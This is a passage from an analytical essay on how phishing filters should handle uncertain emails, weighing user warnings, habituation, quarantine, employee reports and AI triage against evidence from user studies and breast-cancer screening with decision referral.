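Participants lost nothing by turning back, because Alice's Facebook account was not theirs and nobody was waiting for them to open the page. An accountant with a supplier on the phone has more reason to question a warning, so f is probably lower at work than the 86 to 90 percent in this experiment. Participants also faced no real risk if they continued, which may have raised m.

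People who recognised the phishing before clicking never saw a warning, and their absence could hide some ability to tell phishing from genuine emails. The click rates are evidence against this. Assuming nobody set off the same warning twice, participants clicked 71 to 72 percent of the phishing links and 63 to 64 percent of the flagged genuine ones. But they were told to try the links, so these clicks may not mean that the emails had fooled them.

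A single genuine email is weak evidence. It said that an account needed protecting, as phishing emails often do, and a different email might have given a different result. The false alarm was also artificial. In the earlier APOLLO study, Desolda and colleagues used a Facebook email with the same link text, and APOLLO correctly classified it as genuine, so they had to force the tool to explain why it was dangerous. Cau and colleagues rejected two language models for their study because they could not get either to write a false explanation for the Facebook email. Real false alarms come from genuine emails that mislead the filter, and people may also find these harder to recognise as genuine.

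The article also reports some figures inconsistently. It gives the click-through rate on phishing with Claude's feature-based explanations as 7.48 percent in one place and 8.90 percent in another, and the rate with Llama's as 14.62 and 14.29 percent. These discrepancies don't affect the main comparison, in which the rates for true and false alarms differ by only two or three percentage points.

### Studies in which people noticed the mistake

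An earlier experiment from Bari with 300 participants suggests the opposite. In *Let warnings interrupt the interaction and explain*, Buono, Desolda and colleagues (2023) tested two warnings that stop people from opening a suspicious email straight away, one with an explanation and one without. They conclude that the explanations helped keep people from discarding genuine emails that had been wrongly flagged.

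The two findings are compatible. Cau and colleagues had no group without explanations, because earlier work had already shown that warnings without explanations let more people through to phishing sites. Their experiment therefore measures how well people tell true alarms from false ones when given an explanation, but not whether they would do even worse without one. Buono and colleagues also warned people earlier, before they opened the email, when they were deciding whether to read it. An explanation may well persuade someone to open a message but not help them decide about the link inside it.

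APOLLO's own user study is weaker evidence. Desolda and colleagues showed 20 people four emails with warnings, and the false alarm was again the Facebook email. People trusted its warning least, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 4.05 to 4.25 for the others, which Desolda and colleagues take as a sign that people could tell it might be wrong. They also report that 61.9 percent of people chose not to continue to the website after this warning, compared with 76.2 percent after each of the others.

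Those percentages come from a question about what the warning was advising people to do, so they show how people read the advice, not what they would have done. The gap is also tiny. The percentages correspond to 13 and 16 people out of 21, although the study had only 20 participants, and Desolda and colleagues found no significant differences between the four warnings in trust or any other rating. Even if we count the answers as decisions, d′ is only about 0.4. The study by Cau and colleagues deserves more weight because it had 750 participants and measured real clicks.

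Other researchers have also found that people obey false alerts. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) reports a survey in which people chose what they would do with an email, and false alerts reduced clicks on links. The researchers conclude that false alerts do users no direct harm, which is hard to accept if the link leads to an invoice or a job offer. The link restrictions that Petelka and colleagues tested also kept people from a wrongly flagged link.

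### The argument from misunderstanding

The objection that users' poor understanding defeats the grey zone has three premises:

1. Most users do not understand phishing warnings.
2. People who do not understand a warning cannot judge whether it is right.
3. A decision left to someone who cannot judge is worthless.

If all three premises are true, there is no point in leaving recipients to judge uncertain mail. Most of the material for this argument comes from the Bari researchers, who favour the design it argues against. Desolda and colleagues assert the premise about understanding. In their 2023 paper, Greco and colleagues write that the final decision has to be the user's, but also that not all users have the expertise or the time to analyse malicious content. They hope better explanations will make up for this.

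The browser experiments showed that whether users understand a warning depends on the warning, and most participants in the Alice experiment understood theirs. Between 71 and 78 percent in each group said the warning meant that they should not continue, and most of the others said it meant that they should be careful. When people described the meaning in their own words, outright misreadings, such as "the website has a bug", were the rarest kind of answer. Those who clicked through often dismissed the warning as a "false alarm", which takes some understanding of what a warning is. But participants were no more likely to click through when the warning really was a false alarm.

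So the premise about understanding is false for these warnings, but the conclusion it was meant to support is still nearly true. Clearer text is therefore unlikely to fix the design.

People can judge whether a warning is right without understanding it, because the two draw on different knowledge. The people in NEST-Phish judged emails well without a warning. An accountant who ignores the text of a warning and phones the supplier will judge the payment request better than one who reads every word but doesn't call. An explanation mostly repeats what the filter already used in its score. A recipient can improve on the score only by bringing in something else, such as a phone call, an expected delivery or a habit of reading web addresses.

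Explanations can help build that habit. In the PhishXplain experiment by Saha Roy and colleagues, people who had first seen explained warnings later judged new websites with a d′ of about 1.8, compared with 0.6 for those who had not, though the new phishing sites had familiar signs. No one has shown that the explanations help as much with the decision at hand as with the next one.

The last premise confuses adding no information with having no value. A person who obeys every warning adds nothing to the filter's score but is still right whenever the filter is. In a calibrated band from 60 to 95 percent, they are right between 60 and 95 percent of the time, which is more often than many people would be using their own judgement. This would also fit another experiment in the literature table of *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, where the accuracy of the warnings mattered more than any of their other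 features. Greater accuracy raised both the detection of phishing and the share of people who followed the advice.

### Obedience or a block

Obeying the warning makes sense only if the percentages are right and opening a phishing email would do enough harm compared with refusing a genuine one. On mail where the true chance of phishing at a rating of 80 is 4 percent, someone who obeys every warning will refuse 24 genuine emails for each phishing one. Even when obeying is right most of the time, it may not do the least harm. If refusing a genuine email does 5.3 times as much harm as opening a phishing one (A = 5.3B), refusing is less harmful only when the chance of phishing is above 84 percent. In the lower part of the band, someone who obeys every warning therefore does more harm than someone who ignores them all. For an office worker who fears a stolen password at least as much as a lost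 message, A is no greater than B, and obeying makes sense throughout the band.

But if the company is content for people to obey the warnings, it hardly needs to ask them to decide. It could block everything above the lower cut-off and let recipients override the block, for example by releasing a message from a quarantine folder. This is similar to a warning, which *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* describes as a way for users to override the filter's false positives. For recipients who behave like Alice's, a block with an override would stop about as much phishing and lose about as much genuine mail as a warning, without suggesting that they are able to make the decision.

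A quarantine might even produce better overrides than a warning. People usually come across a warning while doing something else, whereas those who search a quarantine folder are usually looking for a particular message, because a colleague said it was coming or a supplier has called to ask about it. They have information that the filter lacks, so the messages they release may be genuine more often than the ones people open after a warning. This is a conjecture, and testing it would take an experiment that sends the same emails to one group with a warning and to another through a quarantine.

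The drawback is that nobody looks in the folder for a message they don't expect, so a customer's first order would stay there unread. Someone who heeds a warning still has the email and can ring the customer. Refusing a link is a smaller loss than never seeing the message, so the true A is lower for a heeded warning than for a block. A mail service could keep this advantage without relying on the recipient's judgement by delivering the text with the link switched off. That would have worked for all three of Alice's flagged emails. It would not stop a request to pay a supplier into a new bank account, because the account number is in the text and the accountant can pay the thief without clicking anything.

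## How a stream of uncertain cases changes the reviewer

The cut-off formulas use fixed values for the reviewer's miss rate m and wrong-refusal rate f. But moving the cut-offs also changes how many warnings the accountant sees, how rare phishing is in the rest of the inbox and how hard the flagged emails are to judge. All of these affect the accountant's error rates, as does how the warning describes the filter's uncertainty. A company could measure m and f, set its cut-offs to match, and find a month later that both rates have changed.

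### Getting used to warnings

*Habituation* means people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, and it can start almost at once. In a brain-scanning study by Anderson and colleagues, activity in the visual centres fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

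Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the process over five consecutive days. They scanned 15 people each day and showed them 40 different warnings four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied, for example by turning red or wobbling. On average, people rested their eyes on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the last. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) report in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* that the varied warnings held attention better throughout the week.

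People in a scanner have nothing to lose by ignoring a warning, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 102 students on their own phones. Each weekday the students installed three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and they had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting. They saw about five permission warnings a day, and 37 percent listed a forbidden permission.

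Students whose warnings always looked the same refused 87 percent of the forbidden apps at the start and 55 percent at the end. Among students who saw varied warnings, the rate fell from 87 to 76 percent. In a survey at the end, the students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, so they had not forgotten what the warnings meant.

The students may also have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. That would explain a decline in both groups, but not why the group with varied warnings did much better. The main gap in the evidence is f, which we can't estimate because Vance and colleagues analysed only the warnings with forbidden permissions. We therefore don't know whether the students became worse at telling the two kinds of app apart or accepted more apps of both kinds.

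### Rare phishing in unflagged mail

People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare. This *low-prevalence effect* is well known from tasks such as checking X-rays of luggage. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. Most of the change comes from people wanting stronger evidence before they report a target, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

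A mail filter makes phishing rarer in the mail it delivers without a warning. In the earlier example, 40 of the company's 100 phishing emails were among the 9,930 that arrived without a warning, so about 1 in 250 of those emails was phishing instead of 1 in 100. Recipients may also assume that an email without a warning has been checked by the filter and found safe.

In *Hacking The Human* (2018), Sawyer and Hancock had people process 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1, 5 or 20 percent of the mail. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent, which Sawyer and Hancock call the "prevalence paradox". But each person in the 1 percent group met only about three attacks, so their individual miss rates were very imprecise.

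The effect is much less certain for email than for luggage, because later tests disagree. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021), rarer phishing made people less able to tell phishing from genuine mail, whereas in visual search rarity mostly shifts the criterion. Wei's master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (2023), used real emails to compare phishing rates of 1, 3, 5 and 20 percent and found no significant difference in miss rates, sensitivity or criterion.

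Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which people became less ready to report rare targets only if they learned after each case whether they had been right. Without feedback, they stayed equally ready to report them or became more so. Feedback on email is uneven, because an accountant who pays a genuine invoice usually gets confirmation, while one who deletes a phishing email hears nothing more about it. This probably makes the inbox seem safer than it is, though none of these email experiments reproduced that uneven feedback.

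Even a strong rarity effect would not make the filter harmful. Suppose that recipients miss 25 percent of phishing without a filter, as the participants of Winokur and colleagues did, and that the filter's blocks and warnings stop 60 of 100 phishing emails. If the miss rate on the other 40 rises to 40 percent, recipients miss 16, compared with 25 without the filter. The filter then prevents nine successful attacks instead of the 15 it would have prevented had the miss rate stayed at 25 percent. The miss rate on unflagged phishing would have to reach 62.5 percent to cancel the benefit.

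Inside the grey zone, the share of phishing should have the opposite effect. In a calibrated band from 60 to 95 percent, most mail is phishing, and recipients who learn this should become more willing to refuse, which lowers m and raises f. But the percentages can be far too high, for example when an operator tests the filter on mail that is half phishing. In that case, phishing is rare inside the band too.

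### Harder cases

An email is usually in the grey zone because some of its features suggest phishing and others suggest it is legitimate. The request to the accountant has the supplier's usual tone but a new account number. Such emails are probably hard for people to classify too.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured how accurately people judge the cases a model defers to them, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Like a phishing filter, their system has a grey zone, based on a model's score for how likely a photo is to contain an animal. Individual volunteers had labelled photos in general with about 96 percent accuracy. The researchers then had 198 paid participants judge 80 photos that the model had deferred. Without any information from the model, the participants were right only 58.4 percent of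 the time.

Some of this drop has other causes. The participants had less practice than the volunteers, and the researchers chose the 80 photos so that the model was wrong on exactly half. But without seeing the model's answer, people were right on about 66 percent of the photos that the model had classified correctly and on only 50.5 percent of those it got wrong, which is no better than chance. An operator who estimates m and f from all mail, rather than from mail in the band, will therefore probably overrate the reviewer.

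Attackers can also make phishing harder to recognise by adding true details. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, a 2024 experiment with 115 students and staff, a phishing email that asked for credit card information fooled 30 percent of them, while one that seemed to come from someone they knew fooled 88 percent.

Language models have made such details cheap to add. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. Their program searched the web for an employee's email address, and small language models turned the results into a profile and then a message, such as a conference invitation. Each message cost about three cents. A researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

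| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1 percent |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7 percent |
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 10.0 percent |
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24.2 percent |

*AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, reports that personalised AI phishing drew 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing, which matches the comparison with the generic email written by a person. That comparison is not quite fair, because employees for whom the web search found nothing received only generic emails, and they clicked on the AI-written one less often than their colleagues did. Among employees with public information, 10.4 percent of delivered personalised AI emails led to a click, compared with 6.8 percent of generic AI emails and 4.9 percent of generic emails written by a person.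 Personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. The emails also differed in topic, since the generic ones were about a password and a staff survey.

BIFOLD expects a larger effect elsewhere, because the models were small and the employees had received training and advance notice. Better models should write more effective phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that 54 percent of recipients clicked on fully automated personalised emails, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 percent in a control group. That study had only 101 participants in four groups. The advance notice in the university study probably lowered all the click rates, so its effect on the ratio between them is less clear.

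Most of these emails would never have reached the grey zone. When Czybik and colleagues tested their attacks on the university's spam filter, it flagged one email out of 3,949. To put warnings on the rest, the university would have to lower its cut-off until the grey zone included a lot of ordinary mail. Staff would then have to tell well-made attacks from genuine conference invitations, so m would probably be higher than in the old grey zone.

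### What to tell the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues also tested what to tell people about the model. Each participant saw 20 photos with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's answer, and 20 with both.

| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4 percent |
| The model deferred | 61.9 percent |
| The model's answer | about 56.5 percent |
| Both | about 59 percent |

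The approximate figures are based on the averages that the researchers report. People did better when they were told that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that people may have expected a hard case and looked more carefully, but they did not record how long people looked.

Showing people the model's answer did harm because they relied on it most when they were unsure. It raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points on photos the model had classified correctly, since most people already agreed with the model on those, but lowered it by 8.7 points on photos the model had misclassified.

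A typical phishing warning resembles the least helpful of these messages, because it gives the filter's answer that the email is dangerous but omits that the filter was too uncertain to block it. A better warning might first tell the accountant that the filter could not decide, though perhaps it should still include the filter's answer. The model's answers on the 80 photos were useless on average because half were wrong, whereas a calibrated filter that gives an email an 80 percent chance of being phishing is right four times in five. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other data or other kinds of reviewer.

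Adding the percentage may not solve the problem. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, cite a series of experiments in which people struggled to judge from a model's stated confidence when to trust it. Earlier work by two of the three researchers found that people decide better when the model's confidence tends to rise and fall with their own.

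### When a wider band catches less phishing

In the phone experiment, Vance and colleagues estimate that each unchanging warning lowered the log odds of heeding the next one by 0.027, from a starting value of 2.082. This means that the miss rate rises roughly from 11 percent at the start to 45 percent after 70 warnings, about as many as the students saw in three weeks.

Suppose the accountant gets 20 warnings in three weeks under a narrow band, and 16 of them are on phishing emails. The company then lowers the cut-off, which widens the band and adds 50 warnings, but only two of these (4 percent) are on phishing emails. Assume also that the accountant habituates at the same rate as the students and misses every phishing email that arrives without a warning. The second assumption favours the wide band.

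| | Narrow band | Wide band |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 20 | 70 |
| Phishing emails with a warning | 16 | 18 |
| Average miss rate | 14 percent | 25 percent |
| Missed despite a warning | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Delivered without a warning | 2 | 0 |
| Total missed | 4.2 | 4.6 |

If the miss rate had stayed at 14 percent, the wide band would have reduced the total from 4.2 to 2.5. Instead the total rises slightly, because the accountant now overlooks more of the 16 phishing emails that already had a warning. The wide band also puts warnings on 48 more genuine emails, and the accountant will refuse some of those emails.

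The defence of the 60 percent cut-off was that too many warnings make people ignore the important ones, but it lacked an estimate of this effect, which the calculation here supplies. With these numbers, widening the band is worthwhile only if more than about 5 percent of the added emails are phishing. Including the earlier figure for working time, 2.5 percent of B per review, raises that threshold to about 8 percent. Habituation is therefore a good reason not to flag everything, but it is far from enough to justify setting the lower cut-off at 60 percent.

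The estimate could be too low, because Vance and colleagues did not vary the share of harmless warnings, and false alarms may reduce trust faster than repetition alone. But the decline cannot continue at the same rate indefinitely, or almost nobody would heed a warning after a year. After changing its cut-offs, a company has to measure m and f again and may need to adjust the cut-offs more than once.

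### Keeping reviewers alert

The simplest remedy is to show fewer warnings. Vance and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. Breaks also help. In the phone experiment, the odds of heeding a warning were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, enough to offset some 29 earlier warnings, though the estimate is imprecise. A mail service can't choose when phishing arrives, but it could interrupt users only for payment requests and logins, and put a passive banner on doubtful newsletters.

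Varying the look of the warnings has the best evidence behind it. In the phone experiment, it cut the effect of each additional warning by more than half, from 0.027 to 0.012. If the accountant's warnings varied like this, the narrow band would miss 4.0 phishing emails and the wide one 2.9, so widening the band would help after all. But a warning with 16 different designs is easier for an attacker to imitate, because recipients no longer know what a real one looks like. Some of the people Pham and colleagues interviewed already suspected that a genuine warning was part of the scam.

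A company can also insert harmless test cases to make phishing seem less rare. Caruso and colleagues describe visual search experiments in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people readier to report targets later, when they were rare. For phishing, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on mail that was 25, 50 or 75 percent phishing and then tested them on mail that was 20 percent phishing. In a later paper, *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (2023), they report that more frequent phishing during training made people better at telling it from genuine mail and also changed how readily they called a message phishing. Detailed feedback worked better than only telling people whether they had been right.

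Keeping this up in a real inbox would take a lot of tests. If 1 in 250 unflagged emails is phishing, raising the share to 5 percent requires about 12 test emails for every 250. An accountant who receives 50 emails a day would get more than two tests daily. Companies usually send far fewer. Slashdot summarises a study of more than 19,000 employees at UC San Diego Health, who received one simulated attack a month for eight months. Those who got training after failing a test did only 1.7 percent better than a control group. The control group received the simulated attacks too, so the result is evidence against the training but doesn't show whether the tests themselves kept people alert. Too many tests could also make people reject genuine mail. Caruso and colleagues cite a breast-screening experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them raise the alarm too readily.

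A daily limit on warnings would protect the accountant from habituation, but the evidence that a heavy workload itself causes mistakes is mixed. Sarno and Neider found that people classified emails less accurately when they had more of them, at least when half were phishing. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, participants with a low workload fell for an average of 2.79 of four phishing emails, and those with a high workload fell for 2.60, a difference small enough to be chance. It therefore makes more sense to limit the number of warnings per person than the total amount of mail. Muric and Minton assume a similar review budget to protect the reviewer's time, but this one would also protect the quality of the reviews. After the accountant reaches the limit, the filter has to decide the remaining cases itself or send them to somebody else.

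## Who should receive the uncertain case

A company that doubts the accountant's judgement can send suspicious emails to its security team. A *warning* leaves the decision to the person who received the email. A *referral* holds the case back and gives the decision to a specialist, such as a security analyst or a radiologist. The cut-off formulas apply to both, with different values for m, f and the cost of a review.

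### What the recipient and the analyst know

Analysts know what attacks look like. They can read an email's technical headers, open its link on an isolated computer and check whether forty colleagues got the same message. This work is also part of their job, while the accountant has to fit it in between other tasks. But in Bono's trial, the 52 analysts who worked without AI caught only 79 percent of the phishing, and more than half of the emails they called malicious were harmless.

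The accountant may know things the analyst doesn't, such as whether the supplier phoned. Suppose half of all genuine requests to change a bank account follow a phone call from the supplier, but only 1 in 100 fraudulent ones do. A rating of 80 percent means the odds are 4 to 1 that the request is fraud. If the accountant remembers such a call, the odds fall by a factor of 50, and the chance of fraud drops to about 7 percent. The analyst doesn't know about the call and has to rely on technical checks, which some fraudulent requests pass because the thief writes from the supplier's own hacked mailbox. If 95 percent of genuine requests and 30 percent of fraudulent ones pass, a request that passes still has a 56 percent chance of being fraud.

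The analyst is better placed to judge the notice about an expiring password. The accountant has no memory that would help, while the analyst can find out whether the company sent such a notice. Analysts are also likely to learn about a successful attack they let through, because it will probably be investigated, but they may never hear about a genuine order they blocked.

The two also bear different losses. If an analyst blocks that order, the sales department loses the customer, but a missed attack counts against the analyst, so analysts have a reason to block too much. An employee waiting for an order has a reason to let too much through, because the whole company shares the harm if a thief gets into its network.

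We can price these differences using the earlier example of 100 emails rated at 80 percent, with B at $100 and A at $500. For the analysts, we use m = 12 percent and f = 54 percent, their rates in Bono's trial when the AI had called an email malicious. They took about two minutes per email. (The table in the paper gives seconds, which can't be right, because they had a folder of files to examine each time.) We assume $60 an hour for analysts, and $30 an hour for an accountant who spends five minutes phoning the supplier and is then right 95 times in 100.

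| Who decides | Harm from mistakes | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, all 100 delivered | $8,000 | $0 |
| Recipients who behave like Alice's players | $9,480 | $25 |
| Analysts | $6,360 | $200 |
| The accountant, for payment requests only | $900 | $250 |

The accountant judges only 60 in 100 password notices correctly, so the harm there would be $7,200, and the analysts would do better. Learning to defer therefore also applies to choosing between two people. This company should send payment requests to the accountant, with an instruction to phone, and password notices to the analysts.

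### Who may release quarantined mail

Microsoft's mail service divides the review of quarantined messages between recipients and administrators according to how certain the filter is. By default, recipients can view and release messages that the filter classed as bulk mail, spam, ordinary phishing or impersonation of a sender. Only administrators can see messages classed as high confidence phishing, messages with malware, and those that a company's own mail rules quarantined.

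A company can change these permissions within limits. According to Microsoft's *Quarantine policies in cloud organizations*, no setting lets users release malware or high confidence phishing themselves. At most, they can request its release, which alerts an administrator to approve or deny the request.

Microsoft explains that users are 30 times as likely to click a malicious link in the junk folder as in quarantine, and that few genuine messages get the high-confidence label. For messages with that label, it also ignores users' and companies' lists of trusted senders, because it found that the lists did more harm than good. Microsoft gives no data for the figure of 30. The difference is probably due more to links being hard to reach in quarantine, where the preview disables them all, than to people judging them better. The figure also has no bearing on f, the share of genuine mail that stays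 in quarantine.

A better argument for the division is that what the recipient knows can outweigh an uncertain verdict but not a nearly certain one. The remembered phone call divided the odds of fraud by 50, which was enough to clear an email rated at 80 percent. If "high confidence" means 99.9 percent, the odds start at 999 to 1, and the phone call lowers them only to about 20 to 1, or 95 percent.

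This works only if the filter's high confidence is justified. In the July 2023 forum post *Microsoft Defender 365* (djolear, 2023), an administrator describes releasing, within a few days, around 100 genuine emails that the filter had classed as high confidence phishing under Microsoft's standard settings. The post doesn't give the total number of blocked emails, so we can't calculate an error rate. But it illustrates the drawback of relying on an administrator, who must sort the mail without knowing which messages colleagues expect.

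A release request combines the two kinds of knowledge. The recipient knows whether they expected the message, and the administrator checks whether it is an attack. This works only if the recipient knows the message is being held. Notifications are optional, and the service permanently deletes messages that nobody releases in time.

### Employees who report phishing

*Phishing in Organizations*, by Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun, covers both warnings and referral. From July 2019 to October 2020, a large company with businesses in logistics, finance and transport sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. The company randomly divided the employees into groups that received different warnings.

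| Warning above the email | Clicks | Share of emails clicked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1 percent |
| Short | 1,427 | 3.6 percent |
| With a list of reasons | 1,289 | 3.3 percent |

The three groups were made up of real employees at work. The shares are calculated as if the groups were the same size, which is almost exactly true. Dividing by the rate without a warning gives a miss rate m of 36 percent for the short warning and 33 percent for the detailed one. Both are about half the rate for a plain warning in the inbox experiment by Petelka and colleagues.

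However, the company put these warnings only on its own simulated phishing, not on real emails that its filter flagged as suspicious but let through, so nobody knows how many genuine emails the employees would have refused. Lain and colleagues point out that some employees may have learned to associate the warning with an exercise.

Training did not make the recipients better reviewers. Half the employees saw a training page if they fell for a simulated email, and that half clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the other half. Of the survey respondents who remembered the page, 43 percent said seeing it made them feel safe, so the page may have given them a false sense of security.

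The employees were more useful when they reported suspicious emails. The company added a button to its mail program so that about 21,000 people could start a referral themselves by reporting an email. About 10 percent of the reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour.

Lain and colleagues estimate that an attack on 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports and that, "with high probability", at least one would arrive within five minutes. If people report independently, the chance of such an early report is 93 percent with 25 reports but only 57 percent with eight. The chance of a report within half an hour is at least 94 percent in either case. A report from one careful employee can protect the other 99, so the group misses far fewer attacks than its average member does. This doesn't help when an email goes to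 only one person, such as the accountant.

Most reports of real mail were wrong. Lain and colleagues give an accuracy of 68 percent, but this appears to include reports of the simulated phishing. Of the 7,191 reports of other emails, 3,531 were about harmless mail and 2,371 about spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves 18 percent for phishing and other threats. The share was similar in Bono's random sample of emails that Microsoft employees had reported, where 11 of 93 were malicious.

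A wrong report takes little staff time if a machine checks it first. The company ran each reported email through a second filter, which did slower checks, such as following links, and used stricter settings than the filter on incoming mail. IT staff had to decide on only 689 emails in 15 months, or about 1.5 a day, and overruled the second filter on 50 of them. In the last five months, the researchers matched the reports to 252 phishing campaigns totaling 28,830 emails.

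### AI agents that sort the reports

An AI agent can now do this sorting and explain its verdicts. Bono gave 167 analysts 25 reported emails each. One group worked without AI, another got the flagged emails first and saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the rest got the same order without knowing that an AI had chosen it. The product normally closes the reports it considers harmless, so analysts read only the flagged ones. Under this arrangement, analysts with the agent's verdicts found 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as those without AI. About 83 percent of the gain came from skipping the closed emails, and the rest from the verdicts and reasons.

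The factor of 6.5 applies to an agent that makes no mistakes, and the agent made none on Bono's sample. The factor falls to 3.1 if the agent catches 80 percent of the phishing, 80 percent of its alarms are correct, and a fifth of the reported mail is malicious.

Closing reports automatically also means missing some attacks. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them phishing, and the agent has the same 80 percent accuracy. It flags 120 emails, 96 of them phishing, and closes 880, 24 of them phishing. Analysts need four hours to review the flagged emails and confirm about 84 attacks, one every three minutes. Reading the 880 closed emails would take another 29 hours and uncover about 13 more attacks, one every two and a quarter hours. The analysts would also mistake about 120 harmless emails for malicious ones.

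At $60 an hour, each of these extra attacks costs about $135 to find, which is more than the assumed B of $100. Bono's conclusion that analysts should skip the closed mail therefore holds on these figures, but it becomes doubtful if missed attacks do ten times as much harm.

### Decision referral in breast-cancer screening

In *decision referral*, software decides the examinations it can classify with high confidence and leaves the others to radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a cautious version in Germany. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either suspects cancer, they discuss the case with a head radiologist and decide whether to recall the woman for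 further tests.

The software, made by Vara, has a cut-off at each end of the scale. In the AI group, it tagged the least suspicious 59 percent of examinations as "normal" and kept an alert, called the safety net, ready for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. It showed nothing for the rest. Radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged "normal".

The safety net shows an alert only after the radiologist has judged the images unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. Of 260,739 examinations in the AI group, 3,959 scored high enough for an alert. Radiologists had already found many of these suspicious, so the alert appeared in 2,233. They changed their judgement in 1,077 of those, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

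Overall, the study estimates that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. But the radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, and some used it mainly to get through the "normal" examinations quickly. The researchers, who included staff from Vara, corrected for this statistically. The uncorrected detection rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so much of the gain depends on the correction. More than half of the additional cancers were an early form that does not always become dangerous.

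Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group. They recalled 1,905 women from this group, or 95 for each cancer found. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, radiologists would have had 57 percent less to read, recalls would have been 15 percent lower than without AI, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher.

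A Spanish trial with 31,301 women has since tried this in practice. Cases the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to the summary by France's Institut national du cancer, the workload fell by 63.6 percent and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. But recalls rose by 14.8 percent, whereas the German calculation had shown a fall of almost the same size. The programmes differed in many ways, so the reason is unclear, but the result is a reason not to trust a calculated scenario before anyone has tried it.

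The Swedish MASAI trial used AI software to decide how many radiologists should read each breast-screening examination. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader with AI support, which cut the reading workload by 44.3 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, gives results for the first 80,033 women randomly assigned in the trial. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and 1.5 percent of women in each group had a false alarm.

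Breast cancer screening programs can also count many of the cancers that everyone missed, because these show up before the next appointment. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* mentions a 2026 Swedish study that found fewer such cancers with AI. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) covers another large screening trial, which has not yet reported results. Mail services rarely have a comparable record of the phishing they delivered without a warning.

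### What makes a reviewer worth asking

The safety net and a phishing warning both tell someone that software has flagged a possible danger. But a warning above an email appears before the recipient has formed an opinion, and it can replace the recipient's judgement. The safety net adds to a judgement the radiologist has already made, and it appears only when the software's assessment differs. Radiologists saw it in fewer than 1 percent of examinations, which should limit habituation.

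Showing a warning only after a person has made a choice is not enough to stop them from following it when it is wrong. Alice's warnings also appeared only after people had clicked, and nearly nine in ten people obeyed them whether the warnings were right or wrong. Radiologists rejected 52 percent of the safety net's alerts. They were trained and could look at the marked area again, whereas most of Alice's players had little to go on except the warning. Nobody knows yet how many of the radiologists' rejections were correct, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to follow these women for two to three years.

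Radiologists also don't have to decide from the images alone whether a woman has cancer, because they can recall her for an ultrasound or a biopsy. A recall causes worry and expense but far less harm than a missed cancer or needless surgery. A phishing warning usually offers only the choice between continuing and turning back. The accountant can similarly check before deciding, by phoning the supplier or pressing the report button, and a company can put both options in the warning.

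Feedback may help too, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Lain and colleagues found that employees who had received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more emails. But the group without confirmation included employees whose reports had all been wrong. Someone who reports many emails is more likely to be right at least once, so frequent reporters would end up in the confirmed group even if confirmation had no effect.

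### Scarce, slow and trusting experts

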